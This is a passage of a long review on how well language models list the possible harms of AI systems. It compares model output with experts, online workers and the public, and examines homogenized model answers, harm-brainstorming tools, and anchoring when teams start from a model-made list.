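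Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 50 business students who had done the product exercise in 2021, before such chatbots were common. The students' ideas scored 0.773 for diversity and GPT-4's scored 0.585. But young Americans rated 400 of the ideas by whether they would buy the product, and GPT-4 had written 35 of the top 40. As with the harms, the individual entries were good but the set lacked variety. The researchers also reanalysed data from three earlier studies and found that the models' ideas were less diverse than people's in every comparison.

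Asking a different company's model may not help much if the models give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

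*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that these figures have no proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all the similarity. How much of the rest is peculiar to models is unknown, because people also often compare time to a river, and Jiang and colleagues did not collect people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few in a small pilot but did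 not use them as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% of the responses used a river. The models also produced 36 other comparisons, but 26 of the 37 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. A study that took one metaphor per answer would have missed most of the rarer ideas, just as the news experiment may have missed the crashes.

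### Why the same answers come up

Models are less likely to mention a subject that appears rarely in their training text. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that models amplify this imbalance by favouring the most common patterns, and that AI safety research should treat the loss of diversity as a central problem. In a small case study, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. The model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the text began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes changed the story to make the nurse a woman. The study covers only one prompt and one older model, but threat lists could be skewed in the same way. A model could list chatbots that leak personal data, which thousands of articles discuss, and leave out problems with the office's Somali leaflet, which probably no article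 discusses.

*Preference training.* Developers usually go on to train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the sameness in models' answers to these choices, because people systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that this preference holds even between equally correct answers, and that collecting more choices does not remove it. Someone comparing two threat lists might likewise prefer the one that mentions privacy, bias and jobs, because it looks like a proper list of AI harms.

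*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and preference training then reduced it. Afterwards, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, all the answers had the same meaning. Some of that uniformity is appropriate, since many factual questions should have one answer. The effect also varies, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some data, produce answers that are too diverse.

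A model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Raising the temperature makes the answers only slightly more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues increased GPT-4o's diversity from 0.618 to 0.679 by moving the temperature from 0 to 1, and higher values often produced nonsense. When one answer is much more likely than the rest, repeated sampling keeps returning it. In the opening example of the *SimpleStrat* presentation, a model asked to play rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times in 100. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces such failures to requesting answers one at a time, since a model may describe a range of answers correctly and still fail to reproduce it across separate requests.

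It is less clear why models from different companies converge. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, but companies keep the details secret. If this explanation is right, models that share such data will probably leave out the same harms.

### Which ways of asking help

Terwiesch and colleagues tried seven ways to get more varied product ideas from GPT-4o. Its ordinary score was 0.679, which was 0.094 below the students' score.

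| Method | Diversity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 | +0.078 |
| Take a need that a student identified and ask for a new solution | 0.739 | +0.060 |
| Add a random design constraint, such as folding flat into an envelope | 0.735 | +0.056 |
| Have the model draft short ideas, then revise them to be more different | 0.698 | +0.019 |
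| Add a random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 | +0.007 |
| Ask the model to make each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 | −0.104 |
| Ask for one idea in each separate conversation | 0.452 | −0.227 |

Random personas closed about four fifths of the gap. Asking for bolder ideas failed because the model kept adding the same supposedly bold features, especially scents. A team that asks for "more unusual harms" could likewise get many entries that are unusual in the same way.

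Personas may not work as well on other tasks. One of the earlier studies that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed asked GPT-4 for business problems and solutions that would reduce waste. There, random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons. More eccentric personas, including Martians, did not reliably help with the student products either.

A pool with equal numbers of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. The best single model in the pool, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.756 alone, so the main benefit of pooling was that the researchers didn't have to know which model was best.

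The simplest remedy is a longer list. As GPT-4o's pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance from a student's idea to the model's nearest one fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. The distance for the hardest idea to match fell less, from 0.762 to 0.711, so some of the students' ideas still had no close match. Returns diminish sooner on simple questions with many correct answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o found 89.8% of the answers when asked for up to 50, and 94.1% when asked for up to 1,000.

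Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers and the probability of each, which they call verbalized sampling. This improves on asking for one answer at a time, but a plain request for a full list may work just as well. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage at 50 answers from 89.8% to 84.3% and raised a small Llama model's from 88.6% to 89.8%.

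SimpleStrat instead divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each. The SimpleStrat paper reports up to a fivefold improvement in coverage on questions with many answers. Applying the method to a threat list would mean asking separately about each language, each benefit and each stage of a claim. It can only help with groups that a person or the model has identified.

Diversity scores can rise without a model producing more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model to avoid whatever most models would write. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. A threat list with fewer repeated entries about privacy is easier to read, but it covers more harms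 only if new ones replace the repeated entries.

### Do current models still do this?

Newer models have narrowed the gap with students in product ideas, though not steadily. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.585, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756 a year later. In early 2025, Google's Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 both reached 0.752, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.495, the lowest of all, because it kept proposing desk organisers. No single model matched the students' 0.773.

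Schaeffer and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was 0.805, about the level Jiang and colleagues reported for older models. Models in early 2026 therefore still gave repetitive answers, but without human answers to the same requests, nobody can say how much more repetitive they were than people's would be.

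Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, and neither asked its models about harms. It is well established that several generations of models tend to repeat common ideas, but not that they share the specific blind spots Allaham and Diakopoulos found in GPT-4. A current model asked for fifty harms from a driverless car, for example, would very likely mention a crash. To find its own model's blind spots, a team would have to request many lists for systems like its own and count the harms that are repeatedly missing.

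## How do models' lists compare with those of experts and the public?

Models usually write longer lists than people do, but people name many harms that the models leave out. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) compared 244 risks that AI practitioners had named for a companionship chatbot with those that language models had produced for the same chatbot. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched any from the models. Other researchers have compared models with paid online workers, professionals and members of the public. Most of them measured how many harms each side named or how good the entries were, which is less useful for finding omissions than counting matches.

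### A grid of stakeholders and errors

*AHA!* (Anticipating Harms of AI; Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) was an early tool that tried to make the search for harms systematic. It adapted the ethical matrix, a grid that ethicists first used to think through biotechnology in food production. Each row is a stakeholder, a person or group that the AI system affects. Each column is a way the system could go wrong, such as rejecting someone it should have accepted.

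The user describes the system and chooses the columns, and GPT-3 suggests the rows. The tool then writes a short unfinished story for every cell. In one story about a hiring system, the reader imagines being an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected and completes a sentence that begins "you may be harmed because".

For the benefits chatbot, a row for Somali-speaking claimants and a column for wrong answers would make the outdated deadline easy to find. The choice of columns also affects the answers. In the two scenarios about detecting toxic language, stories about missed abuse prompted more answers about harms such as stereotyping, while stories about false alarms prompted more about lost jobs and opportunities. The grid is designed for harms that come from a system's errors, as Buçinca and colleagues note, so it has no column for the misuse of a system that works correctly.

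The researchers gave the same stories about five systems to GPT-3 and to 98 paid online workers in North America, and each source completed each story three times. The researchers sorted the 4,113 answers into more than 50 types of harm, then counted how many types each source named for each stakeholder.

| System | Online workers | GPT-3 | Both together | Share of the workers' types that GPT-3 also named |
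|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening employees' messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 63% |
| Moderating social media | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 60% |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 59% |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 76% |
| Lending | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 62% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. For message screening, the workers named 13.7 types and the other source named 14.1. Together they named 19.2 different types, so they shared about 8.6, or 63% of the workers' 13.7.

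GPT-3 and the workers named similar numbers of harms, with no statistically significant difference for any of the five systems. But GPT-3 missed 24% to 41% of the types of harm the workers named, and the workers missed a similar share of the types GPT-3 named. GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost resources and well-being, while the workers wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and harms such as stereotyping.

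Some of this gap arises because the combined set had six answers per story instead of three. A second batch from GPT-3 would also have added some new types. The researchers had also given GPT-3 a few example harms they wrote themselves.

Buçinca and colleagues then showed the results to nine professionals and academics who work on responsible AI. All nine found plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One, for example, had not considered the stress on human content moderators. Several worried, however, that a team would spend its effort reading hundreds of harms instead of thinking them up. Later tools also draw on other material. One of them, Farsight, retrieves reports of real incidents that resemble the user's project (*RiskLens*, 2026).

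### The Futures Wheel

Whereas AHA! starts from an error and identifies the people it hurts, the Futures Wheel, a workshop method from the 1970s, traces the consequences of a change. Participants write the change in the middle of a page and list its immediate, or first-order, consequences. They then list what would follow from each of those, and usually repeat this step once more. In the benefits office, the first-order consequence of a chatbot might be that fewer claimants telephone. The office might then close its telephone line, and claimants who cannot read would lose their only way to ask about an appeal.

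Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had language models do this exercise for four products:

- a companion chatbot
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative
- a hypothetical "death app" that matches people who want to end their lives with providers

Each run used six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as agents. The researchers gave each agent a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, because over 90% of the final consequences in a pilot without attitudes had been risks. The agents worked separately through three rounds. They then sorted their own consequences into risks and benefits, and another model merged the duplicates.

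The researchers ran the wheel 30 times for each product. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. Sorting reduced these to 32 and 58 risks, and merging left 27 and 47 unique ones. The number of unique risks grew more slowly after about 20 runs. The mix of subjects hardly changed between runs, so more runs would probably not have added a subject that the first few had missed.

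The researchers also recruited 42 experts and 42 laypeople through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The experts had relevant jobs. Teachers considered the toy, psychologists the griefbot, and doctors and nurses the death app. Each participant worked alone on a digital version of the wheel. Twenty-four experts and 24 laypeople had no help, and the rest could ask an AI for suggestions.

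People without help produced shorter lists. For the toy, the griefbot and the death app, each group of six experts named between 7 and 17 unique risks, and each group of six laypeople named between 14 and 20. With AI suggestions available, the groups named between 13 and 33.

### What each group named

The agents named very large consequences. For the griefbot, these included mourning rituals losing legal recognition and courts overloaded with lawsuits about avatars of the dead. For the toy, these included profiling that starts in childhood and restricts people for life. Much of this comes from the instructions for the third round, which were to name effects on international markets, public health or society as a whole.

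The instructions may also explain why legal risks were so common, at 11% to 34% of the agents' risks depending on the product. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's comparison with the news, GPT-4 almost never named a failure of governance. The studies used different models and products, but some of a model's omissions probably come from the instructions it is given.

The experts and laypeople focused more on individual lives. Experts wrote that a companion chatbot might not know how to respond in a mental health crisis, and that a griefbot's user might never meet anyone new. Laypeople worried that a child would lose friends who felt less important than the toy, or that a griefbot would distort memories of the dead. For the death app, they thought of lawsuits, including some over failed attempts to die.

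People's entries are often easier to test than the agents'. For example, a tester could spend an afternoon writing twenty messages from a user in crisis and checking how the companion chatbot replies. Bad replies to a user in crisis are not among the 21 risks in the agents' published list for the companion, though the list does include "widespread social unrest and instability".

Seven specialists, whom Fröhling and colleagues call domain leaders, then reviewed the agents' 85 risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app. They added 19 that they thought were missing, including:

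- a child who tells only the toy about abuse, so that no adult finds out
- blackmail with the private data that a griefbot holds
- a grey market in the drugs used for assisted dying
- local authorities that use the death app to put pressure on vulnerable people

The specialists also raised the waste from discarded toys. Neither the agents nor any of the 84 experts and laypeople had named an environmental risk for any product. In an earlier trial, GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 had also omitted environmental effects almost entirely, although GPT-5 wrote about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini. Comparing the models with the 84 experts and laypeople would not have revealed this omission, because both sides had made it.

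The specialists' 19 additions are a better guide to what the agents left out than the length of anyone's list, because the specialists were looking for gaps. The 19 are probably an undercount, since each specialist's session lasted only 45 to 90 minutes. But a few overlap with the agents' entries. For example, one specialist added the grief of children whose toy is discontinued, and the agents had already listed "psychological crises linked to AI withdrawal". Calling the specialists leaders also overstates their seniority, since four of the seven were doctoral students, though all had worked on related subjects for several years.

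The specialists set aside about a quarter of the agents' risks as not systemic, meaning not wide-reaching enough to affect society or markets. Some were too general, such as data breaches, which one specialist dismissed because they happen with any AI system. Another specialist doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

### Variety across subjects

Fröhling and colleagues also measured how evenly each list covered six fields: political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal. A model assigned each risk to one field, and the researchers calculated:

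diversity = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over the six fields) ÷ ln 6

Here *p* is the share of the list's risks in a given field, and a field with no risks adds nothing to the sum. The score ranges from 0, when every risk is in one field, to 1, when the risks are spread evenly over all six.

| Product | Agents | Experts without AI | Laypeople without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
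| Toy | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Griefbot | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Death app | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The agents' lists were more varied than people's for every product except the toy, where the laypeople's list scored higher. Social risks made up most of nearly every list. The variety score is a poor measure of omissions, because a list spread evenly over five fields, with nothing on the environment, would still score about 0.90.

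### How experts rated the risks

Another 290 experts, also from Prolific, rated the risks without knowing their source. They included designers, developers, lawyers and managers who worked with AI. Of the 290, 170 rated the agents' risks and 120 rated those from the human sessions.

The experts judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. In the lists people wrote without AI, the share ranged from 12% (experts on the griefbot) to 100% (experts on the death app). The agents' instructions asked for systemic consequences, so the high figure mainly shows that the agents followed them.

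The other ratings used a five-point scale. Fröhling and colleagues published the following comparisons for three of the products, where "people" combines the risks that experts and laypeople listed without help.

| Rating | Toy: agents / people | Griefbot: agents / people | Death app: agents / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe it would be | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| How likely it is | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
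| Novel, not heard of before | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |
| Present only in this product | 3.02 / 3.54 | 2.82 / 2.91 | 2.87 / 3.54 |
| Requires a lot of background knowledge | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |
| Useful for policy and decisions | 3.73 / 3.85 | 4.03 / 3.16 | 3.96 / 3.80 |

In these ratings, the agents' risks scored slightly higher than people's for severity on all three products, and the differences in novelty were not statistically significant. The ratings therefore do not support the statement in Fröhling and colleagues' main text that people's risks scored low for novelty but were more likely and more severe than the agents'. On a related question about whether a risk was imaginative or surprising, the agents did clearly better only for the griefbot.

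The largest and most consistent difference was that an expert would need to learn much less before working with a risk listed by people than with one listed by a model. For the toy and the death app, people's entries were also more specific to the product, which makes them easier to turn into tests. Different experts rated the two sets, so the smaller differences may partly reflect differences between the raters.

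### Simulated stakeholders that recruit others

The six agents in the Futures Wheel differed only in their attitude to AI. Zhou and colleagues (not the team that made AutoRedTeamer) gave their agents social roles instead. Each agent is a simulated stakeholder, a language model told to answer as a particular kind of person. It may not represent the views of such people, and the researchers warn against submitting its output to regulators as evidence from real stakeholders.

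The system starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. It asks each simulated stakeholder who else the product affects or who else influences it. The roles named in the answers become new stakeholders, and the system asks them the same question. It merges roles with nearly the same meaning and stops when no new ones appear or after a set number of rounds. For a companion chatbot, this process added roles such as parent, clinical pharmacist and mental health researcher.

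The recommendations also link the stakeholders into a network. The system removes weak links and loops so that ideas travel in one direction. Each stakeholder then reads the risks listed by the stakeholders directly before it in the network and lists its own.

The researchers compared three network structures. A hierarchy passes ideas from senior roles to junior ones, a random network links roles by chance, and a small-world network has tight clusters of related roles with a few links between clusters. The small-world network did best in the tests.

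The result is a long list, and the system has to decide which risks go at the top. It does this by scoring the people who named them:

score of a risk = sum of the network scores of all the stakeholders who named it

One network score measures popularity, or how many links a stakeholder has. Another measures bridging, or how often the shortest path between two other stakeholders passes through this one. (A third, which measures how close a stakeholder is to everyone else, did not come first on either of the researchers' main measures.)

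Suppose the benefits office ran this system. A simulated product manager, who names server crashes, is linked to six colleagues, who are also linked to one another. A simulated interpreter, who names the outdated deadline, is linked only to a caseworker and a Somali tenants' group. Ranking by popularity puts the crashes first, while ranking by bridging puts the deadline first. This is because every path between the office and the tenants' group runs through the interpreter, whereas the manager's colleagues can reach one another directly.

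The results for the companion chatbot followed this pattern. The simulated product manager, who had many links, named incompatibility with existing infrastructure, which scored lowest for novelty. The simulated parent, who had few links but bridged separate groups, named unhealthy reliance on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, which scored highest. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even this risk was not new to researchers.

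Both rankings add up scores, so a risk that many stakeholders name will tend to rank higher in each. If only the interpreter names the deadline and ten other stakeholders name privacy, privacy may still come first.

### What the novelty scores measured

Zhou and colleagues compared their system's output with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners identified in eight workshops, which began without any list. Five AI ethics specialists rated these risks for novelty, severity and other qualities. The researchers then gave each version of their system, and each of two simpler methods, a score based on which of the practitioners' risks its output matched.

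| Method | Overall quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model asked to answer as an expert | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders without a network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles, ranked by bridging | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Small-world network, about 30 fixed roles, ranked by bridging | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Small-world network, roles recruited from the first five, ranked by popularity | 4.05 | 3.18 |
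| Small-world network, roles recruited from the first five, ranked by bridging | 3.99 | 3.48 |

Ranking by bridging instead of popularity changed scores only slightly, raising novelty by 0.30 and lowering overall quality by 0.06. Raters scored novelty on a three-point scale, which the researchers stretched to five, so 0.30 is less than a fifth of one step on the original scale. Letting the first five roles recruit others made more difference, raising novelty by 1.12. Without recruitment, the network scored about the same for novelty as a single model.

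A high novelty score means that the system reproduced some of the practitioners' less obvious ideas, because a system's risk could count only if it matched one that a practitioner had already named. If the simulated interpreter named the outdated deadline and no practitioner had, the deadline would get no rating and add nothing to the system's score, however original it was. The highest novelty score is therefore not evidence that the system found risks people had missed.

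The system may well have found risks that the practitioners missed, but nobody rated its unmatched outputs, which would include any such risks along with any nonsense.

The other 136 practitioner risks (56%) had no match. They are the study's most direct evidence of omission, but they did not affect the scores. A method that reproduced three excellent risks and missed the other 241 could outscore one that reproduced a hundred ordinary ones. The study evaluated only matched risks, so its results also do not show whether the missing 136 were trivial or severe.

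No single method could have achieved more than 44% coverage of this reference set, since a practitioner risk counted as matched if any method's output matched it. The true overlap may be somewhat higher, because the researchers compared each practitioner risk with only the five most similar outputs and would have missed a match ranked lower.

Zhou and colleagues prepared two samples of 20 risks for later workshops, and these suggest how the lists differed. The practitioners' sample includes scams, distress when a company changes the chatbot, and uncertainty over who is accountable for harm. None of these appears in the system's sample, which includes more risks related to clinical care, such as users misunderstanding advice about medication. The samples are too small to show that either full list lacked these subjects.

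### Simulated experts' estimates

Models can also estimate the numbers that a team uses to rank harms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated experts with nine human cybersecurity experts. Both groups estimated how much AI would help criminals in one kind of cyberattack. The human experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again.

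The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds, were close to the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often much lower, so they estimated a lower total risk. This gap widened as the AI in the scenario became able to do harder tasks. The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty than the human experts.

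This experiment compared numerical estimates, not lists, and nobody knows which group's estimates were more accurate. But if simulated experts' estimates are too low, a team that uses them to rank harms could leave some below the cut-off, as the benefits office did with the deadline. A narrow range of estimates would also hide uncertainty that might have persuaded the team to test a harm anyway.

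### Who took part

Most of the people in these comparisons were professionals or members of online panels. The psychologists who considered the griefbot may know a great deal about grief, but the study did not seek out people who had used one. No children took part in the sessions on the toy. In the AHA! study, only 15% of the online workers who answered a question about whether an AI system had ever harmed them believed that one had. The practitioners in the workshops on companion chatbots used such chatbots, but all had university degrees and 60% worked or studied in computing. A model's list could match everything these groups named and still leave out what a claimant would have said.

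| Study | People in the comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 98 online workers | Types of harm named per stakeholder | Similar numbers, but GPT-3 named only 59% to 76% of the workers' types |
| Fröhling and colleagues | 24 experts and 24 laypeople from an online panel, without AI | Unique risks per product | 27 to 47 in an average agent run; 7 to 20 from each group of six people, for three products |
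| Fröhling and colleagues | 290 experts from an online panel, as raters | Ratings of each risk | Agents' risks more often systemic and slightly more severe, but harder to work with; no clear difference in novelty |
| Fröhling and colleagues | 7 specialists | Gaps in the agents' lists | 19 additions to 85 risks |
| Zhou and colleagues | 45 AI practitioners | Practitioners' risks that matched any model output | 108 of 244 (44%) |
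| Murray and colleagues | 9 cybersecurity experts | Numerical estimates for one kind of attack | Similar probabilities, but lower quantities, lower total risk and less uncertainty from the models |

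## What changes when people start from a model's list?

A team often reads a model's list before writing its own, and this may change what the team thinks of. Suppose the manager of the benefits chatbot gives the model's forty entries to three caseworkers and asks what is missing. One prediction is that the list frees them to think further. Insults and leaked data are already on it, so they can spend the hour on what only a caseworker knows, and one of them remembers the Somali leaflet. The other prediction is anchoring, in which the ideas people see first influence the ones they produce afterwards. Nearly all forty entries describe chatbots behaving badly, so the caseworkers think of more examples of that and don't remember the leaflet.

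People could produce a longer list under either prediction, since twelve new variations on the rude chatbot would count as twelve additions. Most experiments have counted only the harms people added. To tell the predictions apart, researchers need to know which harms people would have named without the model's list and how many of those they left out after seeing it.

### Teams with an AI tool to hand

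*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten evaluation workshops with 54 participants. Six teams considered a companion chatbot, and four considered a medical system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. Half the teams on each system had an AI tool. Most teams used either the Futures Wheel or empathy mapping. In empathy mapping, a team picks one affected person and writes down what that person would see, hear, think and feel.

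The tool, built on GPT-4.1, could suggest a risk, give a short hint, group the team's notes or look up real incidents, but only on request. An earlier version posted ideas automatically every five to seven minutes, and participants in the design workshops found it intrusive and "patronising".

Govers and colleagues report that the assisted teams produced 48% more impacts for the chatbot and 22% more for the medical system. These impacts include benefits and mitigations (ways to reduce a risk) as well as risks.

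| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Medical, with AI | Medical, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| All impacts | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

The 48% for the chatbot is correct for all impacts, but risks alone rose by only 20%, and benefits made up about half of the increase. The 22% for the medical system matches the rise in benefits alone, from 27 to 33, not the rise in the total, which was 41%. Medical risks rose by four, or about 10%, but the assisted teams had 14 members and the unassisted teams had 11, so the assisted teams named slightly fewer risks per person (3.3 against 3.8). With only two or three teams on each side, one talkative team could account for any of the differences in risks.

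Experts recruited online also rated the risks. They gave the assisted teams' chatbot risks higher scores for plausibility (3.86 against 3.56 out of five), severity (3.56 against 3.30) and likelihood (4.83 against 4.40 out of seven). Novelty scores were almost the same, at 1.83 and 1.80 out of three. For the medical system, the assisted teams' risks scored higher only on how specific they were to the product. Most participants in the medical workshops came from computing, and Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions.

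Govers and colleagues also observed that the risks people wrote were more systemic and longer-term than the tool's, which were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. Fröhling and colleagues found the reverse, probably because they asked their agents for wide-reaching effects. The tool in Govers and colleagues' study had to give one specific risk in under ten words and label it with one of six fixed categories.

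If people treat such suggestions as examples of what a risk looks like, they may write more short descriptions of model faults and fewer descriptions of slow social changes. The tool's hints could also narrow the search. Its instructions for finding a gap in a team's board included examples such as privacy breaches, hackers, environmental impacts and bias, so the benefits office would be more likely to get "privacy breaches" as a hint than "old leaflets".

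The teams mostly avoided relying on the tool. Fewer than a quarter of their ideas came directly from it, and one participant said that nobody in the team wanted to use it until they had thought of their own ideas. Teams turned to it when they were stuck or running out of time. Another participant said that under that pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". A third worried that without the tool "maybe we would come with different ideas".

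Govers and colleagues included unassisted teams, so they could have checked this worry by counting the risks that only those teams named. They compared the number and quality of the risks but did not report that count.

The chatbot teams with AI were also less anxious when asked to imagine being responsible for the system, rating their anxiety at 1.77 out of five, against 2.47 for the unassisted teams. They were more confident about carrying out a risk assessment (3.80 against 3.03) and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. The medical teams showed no significant differences. Less anxiety may keep people working on an unpleasant subject, but it could also lead them to stop looking too soon. The chatbot teams with AI found only a fifth more risks, and their confidence doesn't show that they had found most of the risks.

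### Two different starting lists

Zhou and colleagues gave teams a full list before they began. The researchers recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Half the participants used chatbots several times a day, and 13 said that technology had harmed them, for example through misinformation or surveillance.

Each team read a short report listing 20 risks of a companion chatbot, then built a Futures Wheel. The risks came from the researchers' network of simulated stakeholders for six teams and from AI practitioners for the other five.

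| Average risks per team | Started from the model-made list | Started from the practitioner-made list |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third-order | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The gain was entirely in second- and third-order consequences. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model-made list prompts people to think more deeply about these consequences. That is possible, but they report no significance test for these small groups.

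Every team started with a list, so the experiment can compare the two lists but can't measure how much starting from any list anchors people. The published results are consistent with both lists reducing the number of risks teams named, or with both increasing it. If teams without a list would have named 25 risks each, both lists reduced the number, the practitioners' list more so. If they would have named ten, both lists increased it.

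The practitioners' list may also have come partly from people who had an AI tool. Zhou and colleagues say they took the list from eight workshops with 45 participants, citing Govers and colleagues for the data. But Govers and colleagues report only five companion-chatbot workshops without AI, with 26 participants in total.

Teams seem to have anchored somewhat on the kinds of risk in the list they started from. The practitioners' list included data breaches and a second privacy problem, and the model-made list included neither. Teams that started from the practitioners' list named more privacy and security risks (1.5 per team against 1.0). The model-made list included a chatbot that crashes under heavy use and one that misses signs of a crisis. Teams that started from that list named 3.5 risks per team in the AI system failure category, and the other teams named none. Zhou and colleagues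 attribute the privacy result to anchoring on familiar risks. By the same reasoning, the model-made list may have anchored teams on system failures.

Some harms may also have been lost. Zhou and colleagues sorted the risks into the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy and published averages for four of them in their text:

| Average risks per team | Model-made list | Practitioner-made list |
|---|---|---|
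| Human-computer interaction | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| AI system safety and failures | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy and security | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Left for the other three domains | 2.8 | 5.7 |

The last row is the totals minus the other rows. If each risk belongs to only one domain, the teams with the model-made list named about half as many risks about discrimination, misinformation and misuse as the other teams did. That contradicts the researchers' statement that the practitioners' list led to more risks only in privacy and security, unless they left some risks unsorted. The discrepancy needs explaining because a wrong appeal deadline belongs under misinformation.

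### What people can do once the list is gone

A team can lengthen its list by copying from the model's, so a better way to test the freeing effect is to look at what people write after the tool is taken away. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *FARSIGHT* with 42 Google employees who wrote prompts for AI applications. Farsight, the tool they tested, retrieves incident reports and uses a language model to suggest how people might use an application, whom it might affect and how it might hurt them.

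Each participant spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then used one of three aids to consider a program that detects toxic language, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version of it and 14 used a written guide with 20 categories of harm.

The Farsight group named an average of 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first. The group with the simpler version of Farsight named 3.00 more, and the group with the written guide named 0.14 fewer. Practice alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increases, although the researchers suspect that the guide tired some people out.

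The participants seem to have learned a new way to search for failures. At first, most began with how the feature could fail, but afterwards more began with who would use it and for what. While using the tool, one participant read that a personnel department might run the toxicity detector on job applicants and unfairly reject some of them. The participant then reasoned that the errors would affect under-represented groups more and damage the company's efforts to hire them. A caseworker who learned to ask "who will use this, and in which language?" could think of the Somali leaflet even if no model had mentioned it.

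This is the best evidence here that a model's suggestions can help people think further, but it concerns only the number of harms they named. The harms' average likelihood and severity did not change significantly, and the raters barely agreed on either (0.14 and 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues did not count harms that people had stopped naming, and they leave open whether such tools make people focus on some harms and overlook others.

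### Stories instead of entries

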